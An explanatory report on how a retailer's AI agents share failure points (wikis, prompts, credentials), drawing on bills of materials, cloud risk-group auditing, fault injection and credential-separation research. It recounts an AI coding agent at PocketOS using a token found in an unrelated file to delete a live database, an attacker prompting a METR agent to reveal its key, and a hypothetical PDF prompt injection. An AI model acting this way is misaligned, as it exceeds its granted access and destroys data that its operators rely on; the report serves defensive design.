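Two entries in an inventory can share a name but refer to different things. Two teams may both enter "policy wiki" even though one uses last month's copy. A model name may refer to whichever version the provider currently offers, so agents that started work on different days may have used different versions. The version field prevents some of this confusion if someone fills it in from the running system.

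### What a bill of materials can record

Software companies already exchange software bills of materials (SBOMs), which are machine-readable inventories of the components in a piece of software. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, a Linux Foundation project. The joint guidance recommends consulting the US agency CISA's advice on SBOMs when buying agentic systems. It cites CISA's 2025 list of minimum contents, which now has a newer edition, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

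Ordinary software bills of materials (SBOMs) were designed around software components, and two relevant efforts in 2026 aim to extend them. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group set out voluntary minimum elements for AI systems. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* describes an agent bill of materials, which adds agent components to existing formats. The CycloneDX version is a working draft, and OWASP is still asking for help with the SPDX version.

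| What the register needs | G7 minimum elements | OWASP's agent bill of materials |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, producer, hash and lineage | Name, version, address and settings |
| Tool | General entry for system components | Name, description and address |
| Retrieval source | General entries for databases and data flows | Name, description and search settings |
| Base prompt | No dedicated entry | No dedicated entry |
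| Tool credential | General entry for access controls | No dedicated entry |
| Action class | General entry for intended application | No dedicated entry |

Both describe models fairly well but are much weaker on the base prompt and credentials. The G7 group also considered an entry for how much autonomy a system has, which would help readers judge the damage from a compromise. It decided against a separate entry, noting that jurisdictions may handle the matter differently.

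These gaps matter less because the CycloneDX format lets people add custom properties. OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX* gives an example of an agent that summarises financial information. The properties listed for its web search tool include that it uses a key and that its access is read-only. But the entry doesn't identify the key, so two agents with identical entries could share a key or use separate ones.

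The model creates a similar problem. In the example, it is a property of the agent and doesn't appear in the separate list of dependencies. A program comparing those lists for two such agents would find their shared search tool but miss their shared model. To avoid this, the retailer could give every model, prompt, source and credential its own identifier and use that identifier in every bill that lists the item. The identifier for a credential must not be the secret key itself, because anyone who stole the inventory could then use the keys.

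Some tools go further than these lists. A rule in cdxgen, a CycloneDX program that generates bills of materials, checks agents' instruction files for hidden characters that could conceal misleading prompts. A retailer that keeps its base prompt in such a file may therefore be able to add it to the inventory automatically, but it would need another method for a prompt typed into a vendor's web page.

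The next versions of both formats should cover agents better. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* describes a planned record of what an agent may do, which tools it may call, where it needs human approval and what it has actually done. Each finding would also include its evidence, its date and who made it, which is close to what a register needs for confirming entries. OWASP planned to release version 2.0 in autumn 2026, with approval by the standards body Ecma International expected in December.

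SPDX (2026) published a test version of SPDX 3.1 in January, extending the format to services and operations. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) listed security use cases for AI agents among the plans for the next test version. SPDX's *News & Announcements* listed no final release as of 9 September.

For now, the retailer would do better to keep its own register and import details of models, libraries and tools from bills of materials where it can. A bill usually describes one system, but the register has to show which dependencies several action classes share. Custom properties in the bills could hold the remaining fields, but suppliers may use different names for the same property, and someone would have to match them up.

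Automatic updates can also miss changes. OWASP's draft calls for a new agent bill of materials when a model, tool or knowledge source appears, disappears or changes its capabilities. If an employee enters the wrong date in the policy wiki, the wiki's capabilities stay the same, so the edit doesn't trigger a new bill of materials. The retailer therefore also needs to record each edit to the wiki and each rebuild of the indexes that copy it.

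## Which shared dependencies in the inventory matter most?

The retailer's register shows that refunds and price changes both rely on the policy wiki, the service account and the base prompt. It doesn't show which faults would be enough to make both go wrong in the same quarter, or how giving each class its own account would change that. Engineers who audit cloud services have a method for working this out.

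### How cloud auditors find hidden sharing

Cloud companies run copies of important services on separate machines so that one breakdown won't stop the service. But the copies may share a network switch or a software library that nobody considered. *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2014) proposed looking for these shared parts in advance instead of diagnosing the outage afterwards. *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds* (Zhai, 2015) explains the method in full.

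A risk group is a set of components whose joint failure would stop the service. A company that runs copies of the service on three servers expects every risk group to have at least three members. If all three servers connect through one switch, the switch is a risk group by itself. The switch and one server also form a risk group, but not a minimal one, because the switch's failure alone would stop the service.

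An auditor can describe the system at three levels of detail:

- A component set lists what each copy depends on, which is enough to see what the copies have in common.
- A fault set adds the probability that each component will fail within some period.
- A fault graph adds backups inside each copy, such as two network paths of which either will do.

Logic gates in the graph connect component failures to the outage. An OR gate passes a failure upward if any of its inputs fails, so it suits a server that needs both its disk and its network connection. An AND gate passes a failure upward only if all its inputs fail. It belongs at the top of the graph because the service stops only when every copy has stopped.

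The exact algorithm starts from the components and works upward. At an OR gate it pools the risk groups of the inputs. At an AND gate it combines every group from one input with every group from the others. It then deletes any group that contains a smaller one. In Zhai's simplest example, one copy depends on components A1 and A2, and the other on A2 and A3. The AND gate produces four combinations: A1 with A2, A1 with A3, A2 alone, and A2 with A3. The algorithm deletes A1 with A2 and A2 with A3, because A2 is already a group by itself, and keeps A2 alone and A1 with A3.

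Combinations at AND gates make the algorithm slow. Two inputs with 1,000 risk groups each produce a million combinations, and a gate higher up may multiply those again. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large graph. On a simulated data centre with 4,176 devices, the exact algorithm took 1,046 minutes, or more than 17 hours.

Failure sampling is a faster alternative. In each round, the program flips a coin for every component to decide whether it fails, then follows the gates upward. If the service stops, the program records the failed components as a risk group. A million rounds on the same data centre took 90 minutes and found 92% of the minimal risk groups. The groups it records may not be minimal, and it can miss some. Zhai calculates that finding all ten minimal risk groups in a five-component example takes about 94 rounds on average. That number roughly doubles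 with each extra component, so the case for sampling on large systems rests on test results rather than this calculation.

In the largest test, on a simulated data centre with 27,648 servers and 2,880 switches and routers, the program identified about 90% of the relevant dependencies within three hours. This measures how well it searches an existing graph. It can't find a dependency, such as a shared power cable, that is missing from the graph.

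Smaller case studies show why the search is worthwhile. Zhai examined 190 ways of placing two copies of a service in one real data-centre layout, and only 27 had no unexpected risk group. In a small laboratory cloud, the management software put both copies of a storage service on the same physical server because it chose at random among the least busy machines.

An auditor can rank the resulting groups by size, smallest first, since a group with one member has no backup. If failure probabilities are available, the auditor can instead calculate each group's importance by dividing the probability that all its members fail by the probability of an outage. Suppose A1, A2 and A3 fail independently, with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%. The service then stops with probability 0.2 + 0.03 − 0.006, or 22.4%. A2 alone has an importance of 0.89, and the pair A1 and A3 has 0.13. These add up to slightly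 more than one because both groups can fail in the same period.

### The retailer's risk groups

Zhai designed the method for copies that do the same job. Refunds and price changes are different jobs, so the outcome at the top of the graph must change to both action classes going wrong in the same quarter. The AND gate remains only because the event of interest is joint failure. This adaptation is untested.

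To keep it short, this example treats a fault in a search index as a fault in the wiki, and a fault in a key as a fault in its account. It also leaves out the language model, because the model would appear by itself in each list.

Refunds go wrong if there is a fault in the wiki, the service account or the base prompt, so an OR gate gives three risk groups with one member each. Price changes also depend on the supplier feed, which makes four. The AND gate at the top combines the three with the four to produce 12 combinations. But each of the three faults that can spoil refunds also spoils price changes. Any combination with a second member is therefore superfluous, and the minimal risk groups are:

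- the wiki
- the service account
- the base prompt.

The list leaves out the supplier feed, although a fault in it could badly distort prices, because the feed doesn't affect whether prices and refunds fail together. Anything that made refunds wrong would also make prices wrong, even if the feed were working.

If the retailer gives refunds and price changes separate accounts, which fail independently, there are still 12 combinations. The rows show what makes refunds go wrong, and the columns show what makes price changes go wrong.

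| | Wiki | Supplier feed | Pricing account | Base prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | **Wiki** | Wiki, feed | Wiki, pricing account | Wiki, base prompt |
| Refund account | Refund account, wiki | **Refund account, feed** | **Refund account, pricing account** | Refund account, base prompt |
| Base prompt | Base prompt, wiki | Base prompt, feed | Base prompt, pricing account | **Base prompt** |

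The four combinations in bold are minimal. The other eight all contain the wiki or the base prompt, either of which is enough alone. The feed now matters because a fault in the refund account no longer affects prices, so something else has to make them wrong.

The retailer can't decide from size alone whether to work on the wiki or the base prompt next. Suppose the probability of a fault in a quarter is 1% for the wiki, 0.5% for the base prompt, 0.5% for each account and 2% for the feed. Separating the accounts would then reduce the probability of joint failure from 1.99% to 1.51%.

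| Minimal risk group | Importance with one account | Importance with separate accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Base prompt | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Shared service account | 0.25 | – |
| Refund account and feed | – | 0.007 |
| Both accounts | – | 0.002 |

Based on these figures, the retailer should look at the wiki next, and the two new pairs hardly matter. But the calculation treats all joint failures as equally bad. A thief with access to the payment system could cost far more than a wrong date in the wiki, so the retailer also needs to consider the possible loss when setting limits on exposure.

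The list also depends on which outcome the retailer fears. If that outcome is all four action classes going wrong while they use their original shared account, the base prompt alone can still cause it. The other minimal groups are the wiki and the service account, the wiki and the supplier feed, and the service account and the mail token. A search limited to shared dependencies would have missed the last pair, because only customer messages use the mail token.

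Some dependencies in the graph may be inside other companies' products. If the retailer bought its refund and pricing agents from two vendors, they might not be willing to reveal their components. Zhai describes a way to count the items two lists share without showing either list to the other party. Each company encrypts both lists with its own key, and because the order of encryption doesn't matter, identical items still match at the end. In a test on the software behind four storage systems, MongoDB and CouchDB had 14% of their combined components in common, while Riak and MongoDB had 51%. The result doesn't identify the shared components, and a vendor could make its product look more independent by leaving components off its list.

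### Testing whether the connections are real

An OR gate treats every wiki error as a refund failure, even though some wiki errors don't affect refunds. The simple formula for joint failure has the same limitation. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2020) acknowledge it for clouds in *Check before You Change*, where a faulty switch may disrupt some services and leave others working. A risk group found on paper may therefore not cause a failure in practice, which is a reason to test it with an experiment.

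Software engineers call this fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose to see what happens. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) evaluates agents with chaos engineering, a form of fault injection that grew out of Netflix's tests on its own running systems. The retailer should start in a test environment that can't pay real refunds or place real orders. It can then introduce one fault at a time and give every action class its usual work, including the classes that the register lists as unaffected.

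| Change in the test environment | Classes that should respond | What a surprise could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the service account | Refunds, price changes, stock orders | If refunds continue, the agents may have a key to another account |
| Move the price-match deadline in the wiki to 17 April | Refunds, price changes, customer messages | If stock orders change, their agents may read a copy of the wiki page |
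| Quote the cost of one item instead of a case in the supplier feed | Price changes, stock orders | If refunds change, their agents may use the feed to value returned goods |
| Remove the base-prompt line about making reasonable assumptions | All four | If customer messages don't change, their agents may use an old copy of the prompt |

An agent that mentions 17 April must have read the altered page or a copy of it, because the date appears nowhere else. The tester has to rebuild the search indexes before running the test, and choose cases in which the fault could show. For example, removing the line about assumptions will make no difference to a refund request with a legible receipt.

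Language models may answer the same request differently each time, so the tester should first run the unchanged version several times to see how much the decisions vary. If the altered page has no effect in 30 independent cases, it could still change the decision in almost 10% of cases, at the usual 95% confidence level, so a lack of response is weak evidence that the page doesn't matter.

An agent can also respond to a fault without failing. When a key stops working, it may report the problem and wait, which confirms the dependency and does no harm beyond the delay. Agents seem to handle missing tools better than wrong information. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools, changes what a tool returns, and compares the agent's behaviour with and without the fault. The five agent configurations tested passed an average of 9.2 out of 10 tests when a tool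 malfunctioned, but 4.8 when the quality of the data was at fault. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, which is now old, so current agents may do better. Even so, the retailer should spend more of its testing time on altered pages and feeds than on disabled keys.

The tester needs to know exactly where each fault entered in order to interpret the results. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents software that can delay a model's response, make a tool appear missing, or alter what a tool returns. The affected step stays in the agent's trace, labeled with the fault, so the tester can follow what the agent did next.

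Pairs of dependencies need testing too. If refunds and price changes use separate accounts, disabling the refund account should leave price changes working. If both stop, the accounts share a dependency that is missing from the graph. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical because even the retailer's six original dependencies can fail in 63 combinations. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between agents, mentions an established shortcut called lineage-driven fault injection, which targets the dependencies whose loss is most likely to spoil the result. The retailer can use its minimal risk groups in a similar way to decide which combinations to test first.

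### Repeating the audit after changes

In clouds, updates often create new risk groups. Zhai and colleagues (2020) give an example in which two copies of a database reach the network through different routers. A change to a routing setting then makes both copies depend on one router, although nobody has touched the database.

The original exact algorithm can't keep up with changes like this. It takes about 35 hours to analyse 30,528 components, while Google has reported 58 network updates a week. In *An Auditing Language for Preventing Correlated Failures in the Cloud* (2017), Zhai, Piskac and colleagues presented RepAudit, a faster program that can find the 20 most critical risk groups among 30,528 devices within a minute. But when Zhai and colleagues later tested it on three updated systems, it found 96%, 83% and 68% of the top 50 risk groups, with the lowest figure on the largest system.

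Their own program, CloudCanary, saves time by keeping its earlier results and analysing only the parts of the graph that an update has changed. The researchers simulated a week with 52 updates, most of them generated at random. CloudCanary finished every audit before the next update, in 5.2 minutes on average. The original exact algorithm finished in time for only one of the 52.

Zhai and colleagues also ran CloudCanary on records of more than 300 real updates at a large service provider. The provider's operators said they hadn't known about more than half of the risk groups CloudCanary found, and some had already caused outages. One update sent all login requests to a service on a single machine. Since these operators had training in reliability, a company new to agents should probably expect surprises too.

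The retailer's graph is small enough to recalculate in seconds, so reusing earlier results would mainly reduce the number of experiments. If the retailer replaces the mail token, it needs to retest only customer messages. If it switches to a new language model or substantially edits the base prompt, it needs to repeat all the tests, because either change can affect how an agent reacts to a wrong page.

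An agent audit also has to check configuration files, which Zhai and colleagues say CloudCanary can't yet reason about. This gap is modest for a network but serious for agents, because their base prompt may be stored in one of those files.

### A published guide and its thresholds

Zhai's method ranks dependencies but doesn't define how much sharing is too much. Ozzie Gooen's guide for AI systems does offer thresholds. It is part of the Delegation Risk Framework, a website on the risks of delegating work to AI. According to the website's *About This Site* page, Gooen created the material in a few days with substantial help from language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude. He describes its formulas and numbers as illustrative and says that nobody has validated its recommendations in production systems.

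The Delegation Risk Framework's *Entanglement Audit Guide* describes a two-to-five-day audit that includes an inventory, tests of how components influence each other, and a calculation of the "entanglement tax". For two components, this tax equals the co-failure ratio. In the framework's *Entanglements*, Gooen is mainly concerned with safety layers that check one another, such as an agent and the model that reviews its work. Dependencies shared between refunds and price changes are a different problem, though many of the questions apply to both.

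The guide measures dependence on model providers with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each provider's share of the components. With n providers that have equal shares, the index is 1/n. Gooen classes values below 0.15 as low concentration and values above 0.25 as high. An organisation would need at least seven providers with equal shares to get a low score. With three, it would score 0.33, which is high.

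Gooen gives no source for these limits, but they match figures from US competition policy. On the usual scale, where a monopoly scores 10,000, the earlier merger guidelines classed a market as moderately concentrated if it scored between 1,500 and 2,500, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*. Under the Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, a market is now highly concentrated above 1,800, so the guide's upper limit no longer matches the official one. These figures were meant to help regulators judge whether a merger threatens competition, not to predict whether two language models will make the same mistake.

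Studies of language models give little support for counting providers to judge whether models will fail together. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agree more on their errors, but only by about seven percentage points on one set of questions and two on the other, after allowing for accuracy and other factors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, also argue that the number of providers is a poor guide to shared failures. They measured how well the responses of 38 models compressed together, as a sign of shared structure. This modestly predicted which pairs of models would choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of benchmark questions. They haven't tested the measure on agents that use tools.

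The index also accounts only for providers. If seven refund, pricing and messaging agents ran on models from seven companies but all read the same wiki, the score would still be reassuringly low, at 0.14.

Gooen's estimates of correlation have a similar weakness. For language models from different providers, the guide suggests 0.4–0.6. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74–0.82, but the trading study by Ross and colleagues implies an average correlation of about 0.5, within Gooen's range. Neither study measured how often agents' actions fail together, but the difference between their results suggests that one range won't suit every task. For two models from one provider, the guide suggests 0.7–0.9, while the Delegation Risk Framework's *Correlation Calculator*, on the same website, suggests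 0.5–0.7 if the models are different.

The calculator also understates the risk that three safety layers all fail together, unless it defines "correlation" differently for three layers. It assumes that each layer fails 10% of the time. At a correlation of 0.7 between each pair, any two layers both fail 7.3% of the time. The first layer's failures shared with the second and those shared with the third therefore add up to 14.6%. Since the first layer fails only 10% of the time, all three must fail together at least 4.6% of the time, but the calculator gives 3.03%.

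As with the beta factor, the same correlation produces a much higher co-failure ratio when failures are rare. For two action classes that each fail with probability p and have a correlation of ρ, the co-failure ratio is

1 + ρ(1 − p)/p

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Quantitative Metrics* treats a correlation of up to 0.3 as acceptable. If two classes each fail 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.3 makes them fail together 3.7 times as often as they would if they were independent. If each fails 1% of the time, the ratio is about 31, which is high on Gooen's own scale for the entanglement tax. The retailer would do better to estimate the probability of both failing together directly and decide whether it could bear the loss.

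The guide's procedures are more useful than its limits. In one worksheet, users list the components that would be affected if a given shared resource failed. The retailer needs to do this for its wiki and accounts. In a separate test, users collect inputs that fool an agent and check how many also fool its reviewer. The retailer could similarly collect supplier messages that mislead its pricing agents and check whether they also mislead its ordering agents.

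Some tests need more cases than Gooen's guide proposes. To check whether an agent's wording sways a reviewer, the guide uses 20 cases and counts a change in accuracy of less than 5% as low risk. One case is 5% of 20, so a single different answer can move the result out of the low-risk band. A reviewer whose answers vary a little from run to run could easily produce that change by chance.

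## What does giving each action class its own credentials achieve?

A single fault in the wiki, the base prompt or the service account can spoil both refunds and price changes. The service account looks like the easiest to split, because a second account adds no text to keep up to date. The benefit of splitting it depends on what each new account is allowed to do, how long its keys work and who else can obtain them.

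### How an agent uses a credential

An administrator opens an account in the payment system, chooses its permissions and has the system issue a key. Someone then puts the key where the agent's software can read it, often in an environment variable, a named setting that a program reads when it starts. To refund €40, the language model produces a request for the refund tool, and the harness attaches the key and sends the request. The payment system checks that the key is valid and that its account is allowed to pay refunds, but it can't check whether the customer deserves one.

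The model doesn't need to see the key for any of this, but many agents can read files and run commands on the machine that holds it. In March 2026, an attacker reached an agent belonging to a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, because the login check on the researcher's web app had silently failed. The attacker prompted the agent to reveal its key, according to METR (2026).

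A shared key, like the retailer's original service account, combines the permissions of every class, so a refund agent could order stock by mistake. It also hides which agent acted. If the IT department revokes the key because refund agents are misbehaving, pricing and ordering stop too.

### What each kind of separation changes

The retailer has given each action class its own key, but all the keys belong to one service account, and the payment and ordering keys can each do all three jobs. The IT department can now withdraw one key and leave the others working. It can also tell the agents apart if the logs record keys as well as accounts.

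The retailer may be more vulnerable to key theft with three keys than with one. Suppose the pricing key is as broad as the other two, and a thief has a 1% chance of stealing any given key in a quarter, independently of the others. The chance that someone gains the power to pay refunds, change prices and order stock is then 2.97%, up from 1% with a single key. If each key allowed only its own type of action, a thief would need to steal all three, and the chance of that is one in a million.

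So the retailer needs separate accounts with narrow permissions. Security engineers call this least privilege, meaning that software gets only the permissions its job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle at five levels. For refunds, the retailer could:

- show the agent only the tools that refunds require
- allow a payment only at a step that calls for one
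- limit the amount and the recipient
- remove card details from what the payment system returns
- prevent a sub-agent that reads receipts from paying anyone.

A credential can enforce only the limits that its issuer offers, so other software may have to enforce the rest.

Narrow permissions matter because agents don't reliably restrict themselves. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examined how agents choose between tools with different levels of access. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more access than the task needed in over 30% of cases, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026). *When Lower Privileges Suffice* also tried instructions and extra training to make agents prefer less powerful tools. With either approach, the agent can still use the powerful tool, which a narrow credential would prevent.

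Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. If the retailer replaces a key every 90 days and a thief copies it at a random moment, the thief can use it for 45 days on average. A token that lasts an hour gives the thief 30 minutes on average. Expiry also ends access that an agent no longer needs, which a check at the moment of use can't detect. *CreepScope* (2026), a study of access that remains open after use, distinguishes permission at one moment from least privilege over time.

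Delegated tokens make it clearer who is responsible for an action. If a refund agent uses an employee's login to settle a complaint at the employee's request, the payment log names only the employee. *AI Identity* (2026) describes an alternative that extends OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one application access to another without sharing a password. The agent presents its own credential together with the employee's token, and a server issues a new token that names both. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), from the OpenID Foundation, also recommends delegation instead of letting agents impersonate users.

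This works less well for an agent that orders stock overnight, when no employee is logged in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for clear policies on whether credentials expire, transfer or need fresh authorisation when an agent keeps running after the session that authorised it has ended.

Delegation can also make withdrawing access more precise. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that removes a single link in a chain of delegation. Access to a shared agent continues as long as another independent authorisation for that access remains valid.

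| Measure | One credential can do every job | Logs hide which agent acted | Withdrawal stops every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one shared key regularly | No change | No change | No change |
| Separate keys for one broad account | No change | Better if logs record the key | Better, unless the account itself has to close |
| Separate accounts with broad permissions | No change | Better | Better |
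| Separate accounts with narrow permissions | Better | Better | Better |
| Shorter lifetime for a shared token | No change, but a thief has less time | No change | No change |
| Delegated tokens | Better if each token is narrow | Better, and the person is visible too | Better if the issuer can end one delegation |

Separating credentials is different from rotating them, which means replacing a key regularly, though organisations may confuse the two. Rotation shortens the useful life of a stolen key, but every class still shares the same key. Rotation can also make every class fail at once. If somebody replacing the shared key makes a mistake in the setting that all the agents read, refunds, price changes and stock orders stop together.

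An agent can still make wrong decisions with all these measures in place. A refund agent with a narrow key will still pay late price-match claims if the wiki gives the wrong deadline. SC Media's *After the identity fix* describes a hypothetical case in which hidden instructions in a PDF lead an agent to change a customer's email address and trigger a password reset, even though every credential involved is narrow and short-lived.

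### The PocketOS deletion

An AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies. The agent had found a token on a developer's machine and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

Railway has confirmed the central facts. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had the broadest access available, covering everything in the customer's account. Users had 48 hours to undo such a deletion if they made it on Railway's website, but a deletion requested directly by software took effect immediately.

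Other details come from the founder Jer Crane's own account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He writes that the agent was doing routine work in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found the token in an unrelated file and deleted the volume in nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could delete data.

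Crane also published the agent's explanation, in which the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it is accurate.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens for a workspace, a project or one environment, and concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. But those tokens restrict where someone can act more than what they can do there. A token for the live project might have protected other projects but still allowed someone to delete that project's database. Railway's OAuth access offers detailed permissions, but Railway designed it for outside applications.

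Crane cites Railway's documentation as stating that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, so one permission was enough to delete both the data and the backups. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy, and its customers had no record of bookings for people who were arriving to collect cars.

Crane wrote this before the outcome was known. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to a Tom's Hardware report based on a later post by Crane, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it back. Abdelwahab also says the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable, which is less final than Crane had feared. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site as well, and Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy it used for the recovery.

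Replacing the token every 90 days would have helped only if the old one had expired before the agent found it. A token that lasted a minute would have expired by the time the agent searched the files. But if the agent had received a one-minute token for its current task, with the same broad permissions, it would still have had time for the nine-second deletion. A token that could only manage domains would not have allowed the deletion, no matter when the agent used it.

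### The Salesloft Drift theft

In the largest of these cases, one company kept many separate tokens. Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, owned at the time by Salesloft. Customers connected it to their own Salesforce accounts, which held records about their clients, and Drift kept an OAuth token for each connection.

According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security firm Mandiant found that attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens.

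From 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report for Google in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys, which could have given them access to more systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, which is not a count of confirmed thefts. Nearly 40 companies had said publicly that the campaign involved them, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*.

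The tokens' limits had some effect. The attackers also used tokens for Drift's email product to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, but Larsen and colleagues say the attackers couldn't have reached accounts that weren't connected to Drift. Separate tokens didn't prevent the theft from affecting many customers, because those customers all depended on Drift's cloud environment.

Central control then made the response faster. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. Customers who had connected other applications with their own keys had to find and revoke those keys themselves. A retailer with several independent issuers would have to do the same in an emergency, so it needs to know in advance how to revoke each credential.

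Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main sales product as a precaution, although Salesloft had seen no malicious activity in it. Activities no longer synced to Salesforce, and some automation stopped. Mandiant later verified that Drift and the main product were technically separate, and Salesloft announced that the connection had been restored. The separation had limited the intrusion, but it didn't prevent the service interruption while Salesforce was unsure that the products were separate. If someone steals the retailer's refund key, the IT department may stop stock orders too, unless it can quickly show that the thief couldn't have reached the ordering key.

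Okta, a security company whose products manage logins, had configured Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from approved network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attackers tried a stolen token from an unapproved address and failed. Zscaler, another security company, had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons but kept its token active, planning to retire it by the end of August after confirming that nothing still depended on it. The attackers used that token to take customers' contact details and the text of some support cases.

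A company that replaced its token every 90 days would have had only about a one in nine chance of doing so during the ten days of the theft. Short-lived access tokens wouldn't necessarily have stopped the attackers either, because the attackers also stole refresh tokens, which software uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire.

### What separate credentials can still share

The retailer could open three narrow accounts and then store all three keys in one file, so that anyone who can read the file can use all three accounts. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains how to look for this kind of problem, though parts of its reconstruction of the theft are speculative and the company sells software that does this. An ordinary list of permissions may show that an employee can read a code repository. If the repository contains a cloud key, the employee can also use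 the cloud account, and so can anyone who takes over the employee's login.

Two keys with different issuers and permissions can share a risk group if one administrator can read both. The retailer's dependency register should therefore add a tenth field to its existing nine, recording where each key is stored and who can read that location.

A breach at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, began even further from where the keys were stored, at an outside AI tool called Context.ai that a Vercel employee used. Attackers compromised the tool and took over the employee's Google account. Vercel (2026) reports that they then decrypted environment variables belonging to some of its customers.

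Those customers hadn't marked the variables as sensitive, a setting that prevents anyone from reading the value back. How a key is stored can therefore matter as much as how many keys there are. Vercel also warned customers that deleting a project would not make its secrets safe, because other systems would still accept a stolen key until the customer replaced it.

Separation worked better in the case of METR's stolen key. The key gave access only to publicly available AI models, and the researcher had no access to METR's more sensitive models or data. METR found no compromise beyond that key. But restricting the key's access did not prevent a large loss, and the attacker used credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks. The model developer had given METR the credits for free, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

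Separation can also weaken without anyone noticing. In May, METR accidentally exposed a database that should have held data only from non-sensitive models, but some sensitive data had got into it by mistake. METR thinks the attackers who were probing its systems never found the flaw.

An agent can get around this separation if it can read credentials meant for other work. The PocketOS agent used a token created for another job. Okta's restriction on network addresses might not have stopped it, because the request came from a machine where the token was already stored. Okta also recommends tying each token to the program that requested it, using a standard called DPoP, which makes the program prove with every request that it holds a matching private key. A thief who copied only the token couldn't use it, but an agent that can read both the token and the private key could. Running each action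 class on a separate machine or under a separate operating-system account would give its agents fewer credentials to find.

### Brokers as a new shared dependency

A credential broker keeps long-lived keys away from agents. In the broker Hartman proposes in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, an agent first states what it wants to do. One component decides whether to allow the request, and another issues a narrowly scoped token that expires within seconds or minutes. Riskier requests wait for a person's approval. In Hartman's example, an agent that needs to check a cloud service gets a read-only token for 60 seconds and has to ask again before querying a database.

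Hartman separates the decision-maker from the key store so that an attacker who controls the decision-maker gets no keys, and one who controls the key store can't approve requests. The second protection seems weaker, because an attacker who controls a key store that can create valid tokens may be able to create them without approval.

Hartman's own warning about concentrated keys also applies to brokers. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, software that companies use to send requests to different AI models and that holds their long-lived keys for those services. According to Hartman, the theft affected an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. Hartman's broker would keep such keys from agents but would still have to protect them.

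For the retailer, a broker could cancel the gain from separate accounts. In the earlier example, giving refunds and price changes their own accounts reduced the probability of joint failure from 1.99% to 1.51% a quarter. If both accounts depend on a broker with a 0.5% chance of a serious fault, the probability rises to 2.00%. The split makes joint failures rarer only if the broker is more reliable than the single account it replaced.

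Short-lived tokens also make a broker's outages more disruptive. With 60-second tokens, a half-hour outage would stop every action class within about a minute. If tokens lasted eight hours and the classes renewed them at different times, each class would have about a 6% chance of needing a new one during that half-hour. The retailer could reduce the problem by giving low-risk actions longer-lived tokens, but a thief could use a stolen one for longer. It could also keep a sealed emergency key for each class, but those keys could be stolen too.

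These figures count only whether both classes fail. A broker outage may delay refunds for half an hour, while a thief with the old shared key could empty the payment account. The retailer might reasonably accept more frequent joint outages to reduce the chance of a large theft.

### What it costs, and what nobody has measured

More accounts mean more keys to issue, store, monitor and withdraw. Zscaler's unused token shows how an old connection can become a liability, and each extra credential is another that somebody may forget. Okta's address restrictions required all its employees to use a company-controlled network connection, and its security chief told CyberScoop that such restrictions can take days or weeks to test. Many software providers don't offer them.

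Narrow permissions also block legitimate work. If a refund involves returning an item to stock, an agent whose key can only pay refunds can't finish it. Staff who receive too many requests for extra access may restore the broad permissions to keep work moving. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes common arrangements as a trade-off between excessive access and interruptions.

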